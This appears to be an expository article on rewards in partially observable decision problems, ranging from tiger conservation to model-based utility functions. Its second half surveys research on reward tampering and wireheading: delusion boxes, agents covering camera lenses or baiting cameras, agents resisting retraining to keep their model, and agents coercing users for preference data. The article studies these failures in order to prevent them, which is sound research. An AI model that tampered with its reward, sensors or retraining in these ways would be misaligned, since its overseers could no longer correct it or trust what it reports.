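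The puzzle also shows why a belief reward is not an observation reward. Suppose the agent has heard only two sounds, the second from the left, and opens the right-hand door. The belief reward is 6.7 if the first sound also came from the left, and −45 if it came from the right. An observation reward would have to be the same in both cases, because the latest observation and the action are the same.

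In the formal version of the tiger puzzle, the agent never finds out what was behind the door it opened. Opening a door produces either sound with probability 0.5, wherever the tiger was, and the agent doesn't observe the reward. It can still choose well because it knows the rules of the puzzle and needs only to work out how likely each outcome is.

### Paying for certainty itself

The agent at the doors accepts the penalty for listening only because the sound may change which door it opens. Other tasks, such as mapping a building or diagnosing a fault, aim only at knowledge. Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, point out that a reward on states can't express the aim of reducing uncertainty about the state. They therefore let the designer choose the belief reward $\rho(b,a)$ freely, instead of deriving it from some $r(s,a)$. One natural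 choice is negative entropy, $\rho(b) = \sum_s b(s)\ln b(s)$, which is highest when the agent is certain of the state.

Unlike negative entropy, the ordinary belief reward is linear in the belief. Before the first sound, the agent puts probability 0.5 on the tiger being on the left. Afterward, the probability is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.15, which average to 0.5, so the average ordinary reward for any fixed action doesn't change. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.42 whichever sound the agent hears, so an agent rewarded with negative entropy would gain by listening even if it never opened a door.

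Planning with such rewards is harder but still feasible. Under an ordinary POMDP reward, the value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief. The value of the best plan over a finite number of steps is the highest of these linear functions at each point, so it is convex (it curves upwards). Araya and colleagues proved that the value function stays convex if $\rho$ is itself convex, as negative entropy is. A planner can then approximate $\rho$ to any desired accuracy with linear pieces. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) adapts tree search over sampled futures to the same class of problems.

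In conservation, a reward for certainty would be a poor substitute for a reward on the state itself. Certainty that the tigers are extinct has the same negative entropy as certainty that they are alive. Managers rewarded for certainty could eventually score well by doing nothing, since an unprotected population dies out with probability 0.1 a year and they would become almost certain that it was extinct.

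A reward defined on states can still be about the photographs rather than the tigers. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* notes that one can trivially rewrite an observation-dependent reward as a state-dependent one. The designer only has to include the latest photograph in the state. Whether the reward is about the tigers therefore depends on which variable in the state it uses.

### When to give up on an unseen species

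Managers of a rare, hard-to-find species may go years without seeing it. They can keep protecting it, spend the money on a search, or do neither. *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, 2008) models this choice as a POMDP and applies the model to the Sumatran tiger. The tiger model in the previous examples uses data from this paper.

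Managing the threats reduces the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 to about 0.058 and costs 18.8 units a year. A survey costs 10.8 units and does not protect the tigers. Chadès and colleagues' 2021 primer solves the easy version of the problem, in which the managers always know whether the tigers are there, with a discount factor of 0.95. It finds that the managers should protect the population for as long as it exists and stop when it is gone. An extant population is then worth about 1,485 units in discounted future reward.

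That figure can be used to estimate roughly when to manage if no one has seen a tiger. If tigers are present, a year of management lowers the probability of losing 1,485 units a year later by about 0.042, which is worth about 59 units after discounting. Management costs 18.8 units whether or not there are tigers, so it is better than doing nothing when the probability that tigers are present is above about one third. The true threshold will be somewhat different, because the 1,485 was calculated for managers who can see the state, and because managers can also choose to survey.

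The belief that tigers are present falls slowly under management, because managers have only a 0.01 chance a year of seeing one even if they are. If managers start out certain, ten years without a sighting lower the belief only to about 0.53. Surveys that find nothing lower it faster, the first to about 0.17 and a second to about 0.04. Another year of management would then still cost 18.8 units, with an expected benefit of about 2.

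Chadès and colleagues found in their 2008 paper that the optimal policy follows this pattern. Managers should first keep protecting a species they no longer see. When their belief that it survives has fallen far enough, they should switch to surveys, and if these also find nothing, they should give up and spend the money elsewhere. The more threatened and valuable the species is relative to the cost of management, the longer they should protect it without checking. Rewarding tiger sightings would lead to a quite different policy, because protection hardly ever produces a sighting in the same year and so would look like a waste of money in most years.

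This policy was computed from a model rather than tested in a field trial, so its quality depends on how accurate the model's numbers are. If the chance of a sighting during management were much higher than 0.01, ten years without one would be strong evidence of extinction, and managers who relied on the model would spend too long protecting a forest where the species no longer lived.

### Goals made of events the agent may misread

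The tiger example needs only two states, but many goals concern a sequence of events. For example, a robot might have to dig up gold and then deliver it to a depot. Its position alone doesn't determine the reward, because reaching the depot is rewarded only if the robot has already found gold. A *reward machine* adds a memory of earlier events. The designer names the relevant events, or propositions, and draws a chart of the task's stages. Finding gold moves the task from the first stage to the second, and reaching the depot in the second stage gives a reward of 1.

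Earlier work on reward machines mostly assumed a perfect detector for each proposition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, dropped that assumption. Their robot knows where it is but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it has only an estimate, such as 0.3 or 0.6, that a given cell contains gold. The reward still depends on real gold. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP in which the hidden state is a pair $(s,u)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $u$ the true stage of the task. The agent therefore needs a belief about the stage, and they compared three ways of getting one:

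- The "naive" method accepts a proposition as true if it seems more likely than not.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each stage but treats every new reading as independent evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling predicts the stage directly from the whole history, with a model that can learn which readings are connected.

In the mine, independent updating overestimates the probability that the robot has gold when it digs in the same cell more than once. After one dig in a cell with a 0.3 chance of gold, the robot believes with probability 0.3 that it has gold. After a second dig in the same cell, the method gives $1-0.7^2 = 0.51$, and after a fifth about 0.83. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. In the experiment, the robot dug repeatedly in the same places before it set off for the depot.

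Li and colleagues trained it on the true reward, so it received no reward for delivering pyrite. But the learning program estimated each action's value as a belief-weighted average over stages, and the inflated belief made the trip look worthwhile. The belief reward has the same weakness because it is also a belief-weighted average.

The other methods also failed on some tasks. The naive robot dug at a nearby cell with an estimated 0.6 chance of gold, found pyrite, and went straight to the depot. In a driving task, it learned to reverse through red lights. It couldn't see the light when facing backwards, and because red was the less likely colour, the method recorded no violation. With independent updating, the robot waited for green, but in a cleaning task it stayed outside the kitchen. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of already being done, and the method counted every time step as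 another chance, so the estimated chance that the chores were done rose while the robot wandered outside.

Temporal dependency modelling was tested in four environments, the last of which had a robot car find a pillar of a named colour. In all four, it learned about as fast as an agent with perfect detectors and reached a similar final score, averaged over eight runs. A standard agent with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. Knowing the structure of the task evidently helps a great deal, even if the agent is unsure which stage it has reached.

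The method needs extra information during training. Outside the mine, Li and colleagues trained its predictor on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true propositions and stages, and the agent also learned from true rewards. After training, the agent needed neither. A simulator can supply such labels because it contains the true state. For tigers in a forest, someone would first have to find out where the tigers were, which was the original problem. General-purpose models may reduce the work of building detectors. Li and colleagues showed pictures of the driving task to GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, and it did nearly as well as a detector trained for the task.

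The designer may not have to draw the chart of stages. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns it from noisy records of past attempts. For each record, the program samples several versions of what might have happened, then searches for a simple chart that fits most of them. It learns a new chart when an attempt doesn't fit the current one. Agents that used these charts did about as well as agents that used handmade ones.

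In one example from Parac and colleagues, a robot looks for coffee on a grid where 2 of 108 cells have a coffee machine. When a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports coffee, the probability that there is any is only about 0.65, because the many empty cells produce about one false alarm for every two true detections. Parac and colleagues assume that the probability of each event depends only on its own sensor's current reading. This assumption suits random errors but not a sensor that always mistakes the same lump of pyrite for gold. They also assume that the agent knows for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because someone who can judge this correctly is watching. The designer still has to provide the propositions from which the program builds the chart.

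### Who names the states

A designer who is unsure about the dynamics can still use a POMDP. Chadès and colleagues explain in their primer that managers can treat the unknown dynamics as one more hidden variable. They list several candidate models of the population, and the belief update shifts probability towards those that best predict the observations. But the managers still have to supply the candidate models and know which state in each one means "extant".

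Such lists are usually short. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, a review of the field, lists two states for the tiger problem and three for a parasitic weed. Kaelbling and colleagues count it as a weakness of their own methods that the designer must list the states one by one.

An agent that learns its own model has no such list. Suppose it watches the forest through cameras and trains a neural network to predict the next image. The network may summarise past images in a few hundred numbers, which may contain all the evidence from those images about whether a tiger is alive. But the reward $r(\text{extant},a)$ can't use those numbers as input until someone works out which combinations mean that the tigers are extant.

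## Utilities defined on a model the agent has learned

A designer who can't interpret an agent's learned model can still give the agent a goal in terms of its inputs, such as a high reading from the cameras. Two papers from 2011 argued that a capable agent would meet such goals by corrupting its inputs. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied a year later that the designer should instead define the goal in terms of the learned model. The designer would describe what they value in advance, and the agent would learn a model and then look for a match in it.

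### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a programmable filter between the world and the agent. If the world sends out the signal $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent chooses the function $d_t$ at every step, along with its ordinary action. The filter initially passes signals through unchanged. Ring and Orseau call the filter a delusion box and use it to represent any way the agent could tamper with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

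Their main argument concerns an agent like AIXI, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. With the box it can set every reward to 1, so trying to use it is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

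$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.725, the expected reward for honest protection in the invented reserve, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 78% sure that there is one. Ring and Orseau assume that it can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be. (*Delusion Box*, an online entry on the idea, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its reward channel.)

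Ring and Orseau expect two other agents to use the box as well. An agent whose goal is a particular pattern of observations programs the box to output the shortest such pattern, and an agent that wants to predict its observations makes the box output something predictable. Both stop observing the outside world, whereas the reward-maximiser overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the output of its own program can't teach it about the world outside. Ring and Orseau support these claims with arguments, not full proofs.

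Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made a related argument that needs no box. An agent trained on reward will alter its environment so that the reward keeps coming, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted. His alternative is an agent with a pool of possible utility functions $U$ and a probability for each, which the agent updates from its history. As the forum essay *Value learners & wireheading* describes the design, the agent weighs every possible future history $h$ by how likely its action makes it, and by which utility functions would then be probable:

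$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

This agent has no reward signal to overwrite, but much still depends on the rule for $P(U \mid h)$. For example, if a ranger's praise makes an easily satisfied utility function more probable no matter how the agent obtained the praise, the agent can gain by extracting praise. Each $U$ is also still a function of the history, not of hidden states.

### Hibbard's construction

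Ideally, an agent would compute utility from the actual state of its environment. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, regards this as impossible and proposes computing it from the agent's own model instead. He explains the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting and reasonably happy. If he watches a film in the evening, his eyes and ears receive false information about the world, but he knows it is a film and doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs.

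The agent first chooses the most probable model of its history. Candidate models are programs that may involve chance, and the agent selects

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q\; P(h \mid q)\,2^{-|q|},$$

where $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$, given the actions, and $|q|$ is its length in bits. Take a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. A program three bits longer would have to make the history more than eight times as probable to win, which is impossible here because the probability would exceed 1. With more data, longer programs get their chance. No one knows an algorithm that always finds the best program, so a practical agent would have to settle for a good one.

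The designer's utility function then takes the internal states of this model as an input. Let $z$ be a sequence of those states and $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ the utility of that sequence together with the history. The agent doesn't know which sequence occurred, so it averages:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

This has the same form as the belief reward in a POMDP, except that the agent learns the model instead of getting it from the designer. Unlike AIXI, which averages over every program, Hibbard's agent uses a single model, so the designer's goal needs to make sense in only one program. However, the agent ignores the second most probable program, even if it is nearly as probable as the first and implies that the cameras are unreliable.

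The agent has no model at first, so it starts with a training utility that makes it explore. It switches to the designer's utility function once its predictions are good enough, though in a changing world it may need to alternate between the two.

How the designer writes the utility function depends on what the designer knows about the environment in advance. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can supply the model. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't define a utility function on the model. Hibbard adds that such a designer couldn't write a good function of observations either, and that relying on received reward makes the strong assumption that the reward correctly indicates what the agent should do. The physical world lies between these extremes. The designer can't predict what form the agent's model will take, but knows that the world contains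 people, businesses, pollutants and crops.

For such a world, the designer writes a specification, and the agent matches it to a structure in its model. Hibbard's example is a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The specification might include Smith's address, a description of him, photographs, and an account of what health is. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. The match may change as the model changes. Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe one.

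### An agent that leaves its sensors alone

Hibbard's first example is a world of three variables, each either 1 or 0:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \ \text{ with probability } 0.99, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the remaining 1% of cases $s_t$ takes the opposite value. The agent has two sensors, which normally show $s$ and $v$, and it never observes $r$. As long as no reversal occurs, the world usually runs through a cycle of seven steps:

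| Step | $s$ (visible) | $r$ (never visible) | $v$ (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(If all three variables are 0, they stay at 0 until a reversal.)

The agent can't influence any of this, but it controls four switches, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. When $b$ is on, the sensors show $c$ and $d$ in place of $s$ and $v$, so $b$ acts as the delusion box. Switch $a$ is the agent's guess at the value of "the environment variable that is not observed", and the utility is 1 when the guess is correct and 0 otherwise.

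Hibbard argues that the agent will almost certainly learn the true rules. Two variables have only four combinations of values, too few to track a seven-step cycle. When the agent turns $b$ on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the right step, so the count must be stored outside the sensors. Three environment variables are enough to explain this. Hibbard also ran a program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules, written in two equivalent ways, reproduced the readings. But if the rare reversals happened to occur whenever the agent guessed 1, it might wrongly conclude that its guesses affect $s$.

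Once the agent has learned the true rules, only $r$ fits the specification. Let $p$ be the probability that $r_t = 1$, given the history. Guessing 1 has an expected utility of $p$, and guessing 0 has an expected utility of $1-p$. The agent's highest achievable expected utility is the larger of the two, which rises as the agent becomes more certain of the value of $r_t$.

With clear sensors the agent is always certain, because $r_t$ equals $s_{t-1}$, which it saw one step earlier. If it turns on $b$, it has to predict $s$ from a rule that fails 1% of the time. After one hidden step its next guess is right with probability 0.99. Errors accumulate, so this probability falls to about 0.96 after seven hidden steps, 0.72 after seventy and 0.51 after 350. The forged readings don't help, because the model includes the sensors showing $c$ and $d$ when $b$ is on. The agent therefore leaves $b$ off.

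A sensor-based utility would have the opposite effect. If the agent got 1 whenever its first sensor showed 1, it would average 0.5 per step with unaltered sensors, because $s$ is 1 half the time in the long run, and 1 per step if it overwrote them. Hibbard notes that his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, since they considered utilities that depend only on observations, while his also depends on the agent's actions. An agent that takes into account that it overwrote a sensor learns nothing from a high reading.

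In his second example, the agent must predict a variable it can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that watches the variable predicts correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one that covers its sensor.

### Where the result stops

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no theorem about a broad class of agents. His general explanation is that the agent must estimate its environment accurately to maximise utility. This is true in both examples, but they reward a correct guess, and many goals don't.

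Giving John Smith a check-up, like listening at the two doors, is valuable only if the result could change what the agent does, such as which medicine it gives him. The agent also gains nothing by forging a good result, provided its model includes the forgery. So the construction removes the benefit of tampering quite generally, but the agent has a reason to keep its sensors clear only when it can use the information.

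Hibbard points out that even that reason disappears in a deterministic world. If the rule for $s$ never failed, an agent that had learned it and knew the current state could predict $r$ forever. It would lose nothing by covering its sensors, so even a trivial benefit, such as saving power, would be enough to make it cover them.

A more serious difficulty is that the model may be wrong in ways that the data can't reveal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, which defends the approach, replies that inaccurate models lead to serious failures much simpler than tampering. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a good answer for errors that the agent soon discovers. But a model in which the reserve becomes rich while bait is there, and then returns to its former condition, can predict exactly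 the same camera reports as the true model. An agent with this model would bait the cameras and assign itself a high utility. Hibbard's preference for short programs might still count against such a model.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give a definition that makes this gap precise. They assume that the designer's true utility $\dot u$ depends on the sequence of states, and convert it into a utility on histories by taking the average

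$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\,\dot u(s_{1:\infty}) \mid h\,],$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment. An agent's misalignment is the expected absolute difference between this and its own utility, with both on a common scale. Hibbard's $u(h)$ is a similar average, but it uses $q_0$, the agent's model, in place of $\mu$. Misalignment can therefore be large even if the designer chose the right thing to value.

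The matching step is also much easier in the example than it would be in practice, because only one variable fits the description "the environment variable that is not observed". A model of the physical world would probably contain several things that partly fit a description of John Smith's health, including his appearance on camera and his medical record. Hibbard's construction requires a method for matching concepts between models but doesn't include one. Researchers have since proposed such methods.

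Recent theory supports Hibbard's premise that there will be a model to match. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents must learn a model to pursue goals flexibly enough, and gives an algorithm that recovers it with bounded error. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when someone changes or hides parts of the environment. These agents' behaviour determines an approximate causal model of whatever affects their utility, and the model is exact if they always act optimally. The illustration in *Math for AI safety* assumes that the agent's utility is already known, whereas Hibbard's designer needs to understand the model before the utility has a definite meaning.

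*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) later extended the approach to human values. Hibbard argues that no set of rules adequately describes these values, so the agent should learn them statistically. Such an agent might find it easier to change people's values than to satisfy them. To address this, he proposes evaluating outcomes at one time by the values of people at a different time, which might be before the agent could influence them.

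### Which designs remove which incentive

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that Hibbard covers only specific cases, and they look for conditions that apply to whole classes of agents. They draw each decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with a square for every action, a circle for every chance variable and a diamond for every reward. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it acts. An agent can have an incentive to change a variable as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from an action through that variable to a reward. This holds however capable the agent is, but such a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

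The reward normally comes from a program that takes information about the world as input, and an agent could interfere with either the program or its input. Everitt and colleagues call interference with the program "reward function tampering". Interference with the input is observation tampering.

One comparison of designs against reward function tampering uses a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and 1.

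| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to 1 and gathers everything |
| Current program, planning for changes | What the present program would pay, knowing that a new program would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current program, ignoring changes | What the present program would pay, planning as if it will never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds |
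| Direct learning | The intended reward, which it infers from the user's data | Visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | What the program would have paid if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Works out that it should gather diamonds |

All the alternatives remove the incentive to switch on both rewards, but they have different drawbacks. The agent that plans for changes protects its reward program from accidents but also from correction. A direct learner needs a formula for how the user's data depend on what the user wants. It can't learn this formula from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so any mistake the designer makes in the formula remains. Direct and counterfactual learners may seek more information than the user wishes to give. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates people about their preferences.

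None of these designs by itself protects the program's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area, its best plan is to cover the lens with pictures and walk to that area.

A reward on the history can prevent this in principle. The designer can give reward only while the agent follows one particular policy, such as a step up, then steps to the right, then a stop. This works if some fixed policy reliably does the task, but Everitt and colleagues admit that programming the policy directly would usually be easier. Their other remedy is Hibbard's, which they write as a reward $R(B_t)$ on the agent's belief state $B_t$, which may be a probability distribution or the internal numbers of a neural network. In the grid, the camera starts clear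 and the agent can clear it again later, so tracking the real diamonds helps a model predict future images.

An agent that uses beliefs when it plans can still have an incentive to tamper with its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses an agent that plans correctly over beliefs in a POMDP but maximises the reward it receives. One of its actions rewires the reward so that the agent receives a fixed high reward at every later step. Under the paper's assumptions, taking this action beats every plan without tampering, and the proof also applies to an agent that plans over histories. To remove the incentive, the designer has to make the belief the input to the reward.

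Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to work on the agent's motives at all. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) says that the remedy for tampering is an architecture in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption would hold against a sufficiently capable agent. A trainer may also get no warning, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an agent with no chance to tamper during training could later work out where its rewards had come from. It cites evidence of weak tampering by leading AI models in engineered scenarios. If tampering becomes more widespread, there is a strong case for both securing the reward signal and working on the agent's motives. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) divides tampering in the same way but treats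 instrumental goals as something to manage rather than eliminate.

### When the model itself can change

If an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, the agent can also affect its reward by altering the process that forms them. Hibbard proved that a self-modifying agent will never replace its utility function if it rewrites itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current standards. He assumed that the environment can't read or change the agent's program. He treated the model separately because the agent revises it based on its history, not on which model would lead to higher utility.

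Everitt and colleagues allow for other changes to the model, by the agent or through further training. Suppose the belief state is a pair of numbers, where the first is the probability that the reserve is rich. The belief (0.9, 0.1) means that the reserve is probably rich. If retraining reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that still reads the first number would now reward the agent for a poor reserve, even though the forest has not changed.

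How the agent responds to changes in its model depends on how it plans. If it takes such changes into account, it may try to preserve its present model, because a different one would lead its future self to pursue something else. It would have no reason to delude itself, but it might resist useful retraining. An agent that plans as if its model will never change has no incentive to protect or corrupt it, as long as the reward program stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The designer can then retrain the agent, but the agent won't guard against harmful changes, so the designer would have to check after each round of training that the reward program still reads the beliefs correctly.

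The reward program might also misinterpret the agent's beliefs even if the model never changes. If it classifies some unusual belief state as "rich reserve", the agent can earn reward by getting into that state. Everitt and colleagues count this as gaming, not tampering, and their designs don't prevent it. They have not tested the designs in practical learning systems, and describe doing so as an important next step.

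Finally, the belief state has to contain the valued quantity. It summarises the history, so it can't contain information that the history lacks. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the quantity only if some possible future observation would reveal it. Real diamonds meet this condition because the agent can clear its lens and look again, but the happiness of a friend who disappeared ten years ago may not, because the agent may never be able to observe any sign of it.

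## Rewards restricted to hidden states that experiments can test

If an agent will never observe any sign of whether a lost friend is happy, it can never learn which of its actions would help. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) builds a theory of learning around this limit. In this theory, two hidden states may have different rewards only if some course of action would make some observations more probable in one state than in the other. The agent doesn't have to take that course of action, and it may go for long periods with no sign of how well it is doing.

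Kosoy's first example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. If the donation saves someone in Africa, Alice will probably never see it. But somebody could measure whether that person is alive and well, so the rule allows her to value that outcome. Kosoy also considers artificial agents that estimate their reward by asking people, who can't answer questions constantly.

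### Two hypotheses that no observation can separate

A POMDP with a reward on hidden states looks like the obvious framework for such agents. Kosoy shows that it fails if the agent has to learn the dynamics. Her world has a starting state with reward ½, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions, $a_+$ and $a_-$, and two hypotheses about what they do:

| Action | Next state under hypothesis $T_+$ | Next state under hypothesis $T_-$ |
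|---|---|---|
| $a_+$ | Good | Bad |
| $a_-$ | Bad | Good |

The agent knows the reward of each state, and no mistake is permanent, because the right action leads to the good state from anywhere. But the agent can never find out which action is right, because it receives the same observation at every step, whatever happens.

Replacing the hidden reward with the belief reward, its expected value given the history, seems to remove the difficulty. Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Its observations never change, so its belief doesn't either, and after the first step either action has an expected reward of ½. The expected total is therefore

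$$\tfrac12\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

which is 5 if $\gamma = 0.9$. The true reward gives the same expected total, since averaging over hidden states preserves expected utility.

It does not preserve regret, which compares the agent with one that knew the true environment from the start. Under the true reward, the informed agent earns ½ at the first step and 1 at every later step:

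$$\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 9.5 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.9.$$

The uninformed agent's regret is 4.5. Under the belief reward, the informed agent also earns ½ at every step, because the reward formula still uses the original uncertainty. In Kosoy's words, this agent "still pretends not to know the true environment" when it computes its reward. Both agents earn a total of 5, so the regret is zero.

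The difference matters because theorists usually prove that an agent can learn by showing that its regret per step shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In this example, the regret per step (total regret multiplied by $1-\gamma$) is $\gamma/2$ under the true reward, so it rises towards one half. Under the belief reward, an agent that has learned nothing would get a perfect score. The belief reward is still sound for choosing a plan under a given belief, though Kosoy warns that it is a more complicated function, which may slow down a general-purpose learning algorithm.

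### States as predictions

Kosoy blames the failure on rewarding states that are "just abstract labels in a model". She replaces them with *instrumental states*. An instrumental state $\mu$ is a set of predictions that gives, for every way the agent might act from now on, the probability of every sequence of observations that could follow. The good and bad states in her example lead to identical predictions, so they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Any model with the same actions and observations yields such predictions, whatever objects it contains, so nobody has to translate the reward from one model's ontology into another's.

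The reward $R(\mu)$ must be *affine*, which means that the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards:

$$R\big(p\mu + (1-p)\nu\big) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu).$$

In the invented reserve, an unbaited survey reports "high" with probability 0.9 if the reserve is rich and 0.2 if it is poor. Suppose there are also middling reserves, where the probability of a high report is 0.55. Suppose too that the cameras last for only one survey and there is no other evidence. If a hidden fair coin toss decides whether a reserve is rich or poor, the probability of a high report is also 0.55, so no experiment could distinguish this case from a middling reserve. If rich is worth 1 and poor is worth 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 on average. A middling reserve must then also be worth 0.5, because otherwise the reward would depend on a difference that no experiment could detect.

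The requirement weakens if the managers can run more experiments. With two independent surveys, the coin toss produces two high reports with probability 0.425, while the middling reserve produces them with probability 0.3025. The coin toss and the middling reserve are now different instrumental states, so the designer can choose the reward of a middling reserve freely.

The reward must also be *continuous*. If two states imply the same predictions for the first n steps, their rewards must be close, and the permitted gap must shrink to zero as n grows. A reward that is 1 if an alarm will ever ring and 0 otherwise breaks this condition. A state in which the alarm rings after a million steps looks the same until then as one in which it never rings, but their rewards differ by 1. An observer who has heard nothing so far could not rule out a later ring, however long they had listened.

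These conditions turn out to describe exactly the rewards that experiments can measure. Kosoy defines an experiment as a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score $r(h)$ for the history it produces. She proves that the expected score is always a continuous and affine function of the instrumental state in which the experiment began. Conversely, for every continuous and affine reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose scores lie between −2 and 2 and whose expected score equals the reward:

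$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(h) \mid \text{the experiment starts in } \mu\,].$$

The score is an unbiased estimate of the reward, so it equals the reward on average but may differ from it in any one trial. For a reserve that is either rich or poor, the experiment can be a single unbaited survey that scores $8/7$ for a high report and $-2/7$ for a low one. A high report has probability $0.9$ if the reserve is rich and $0.2$ if it is poor, so the average score is $0.9 \times 8/7 - 0.1 \times 2/7 = 1$ for a rich reserve and $0.2 \times 8/7 - 0.8 \times 2/7 = 0$ for a poor one. If a reward depends on two tests that the agent can't both carry out, the agent can run one chosen at random and scale up its score to compensate.

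The agent's reward is the average score the experiment would give if it began now, not a score the agent collects from running it. The agent is therefore rewarded for a rich reserve even in years without a survey. The choice of experiment still affects whether the agent gains by tampering with its observations. A reward based on a plain survey would encourage it to bait the cameras, but one based on an experiment that first removes any bait would not. If the agent wrecked the cameras for good and nothing else showed what lived in the forest, every experiment would have the same predicted results for rich and poor reserves, so the designer would have to give both the same reward.

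Kosoy also considers a looser version, in which the reward can depend on the history as well as the current instrumental state. An agent can still estimate such a reward, but only if it remembers the whole history. She prefers the strict version as a model of goal-directed behaviour because, in the looser version, every policy is optimal for some reward.

### The cost of learning without seeing the reward

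An experiment that reveals a hidden state may also destroy what the agent values. Kosoy imagines an agent, Clippy, that wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control machinery that can bend scrap metal into paperclips, and sounds from the box give only hints of what is happening inside. Clippy can look through a window by opening a shutter, but opening the shutter makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. Clippy can open it occasionally to learn what the levers do, but must keep it closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

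A reward can also be hidden when the whole state is visible. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot must sort balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and others are solid silver, and the robot sees the position, colour and size of each. It doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to experiment with a ball to tell whether it has sorted them correctly.

For problems like this one, where the agent observes the state but doesn't know the dynamics, Kosoy proves a bound on regret. Her agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current belief, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then it runs the experiment that estimates the reward, updates its belief and picks again. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the regret per step is at most a constant times

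$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_1+1)(D_2+1)\,(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

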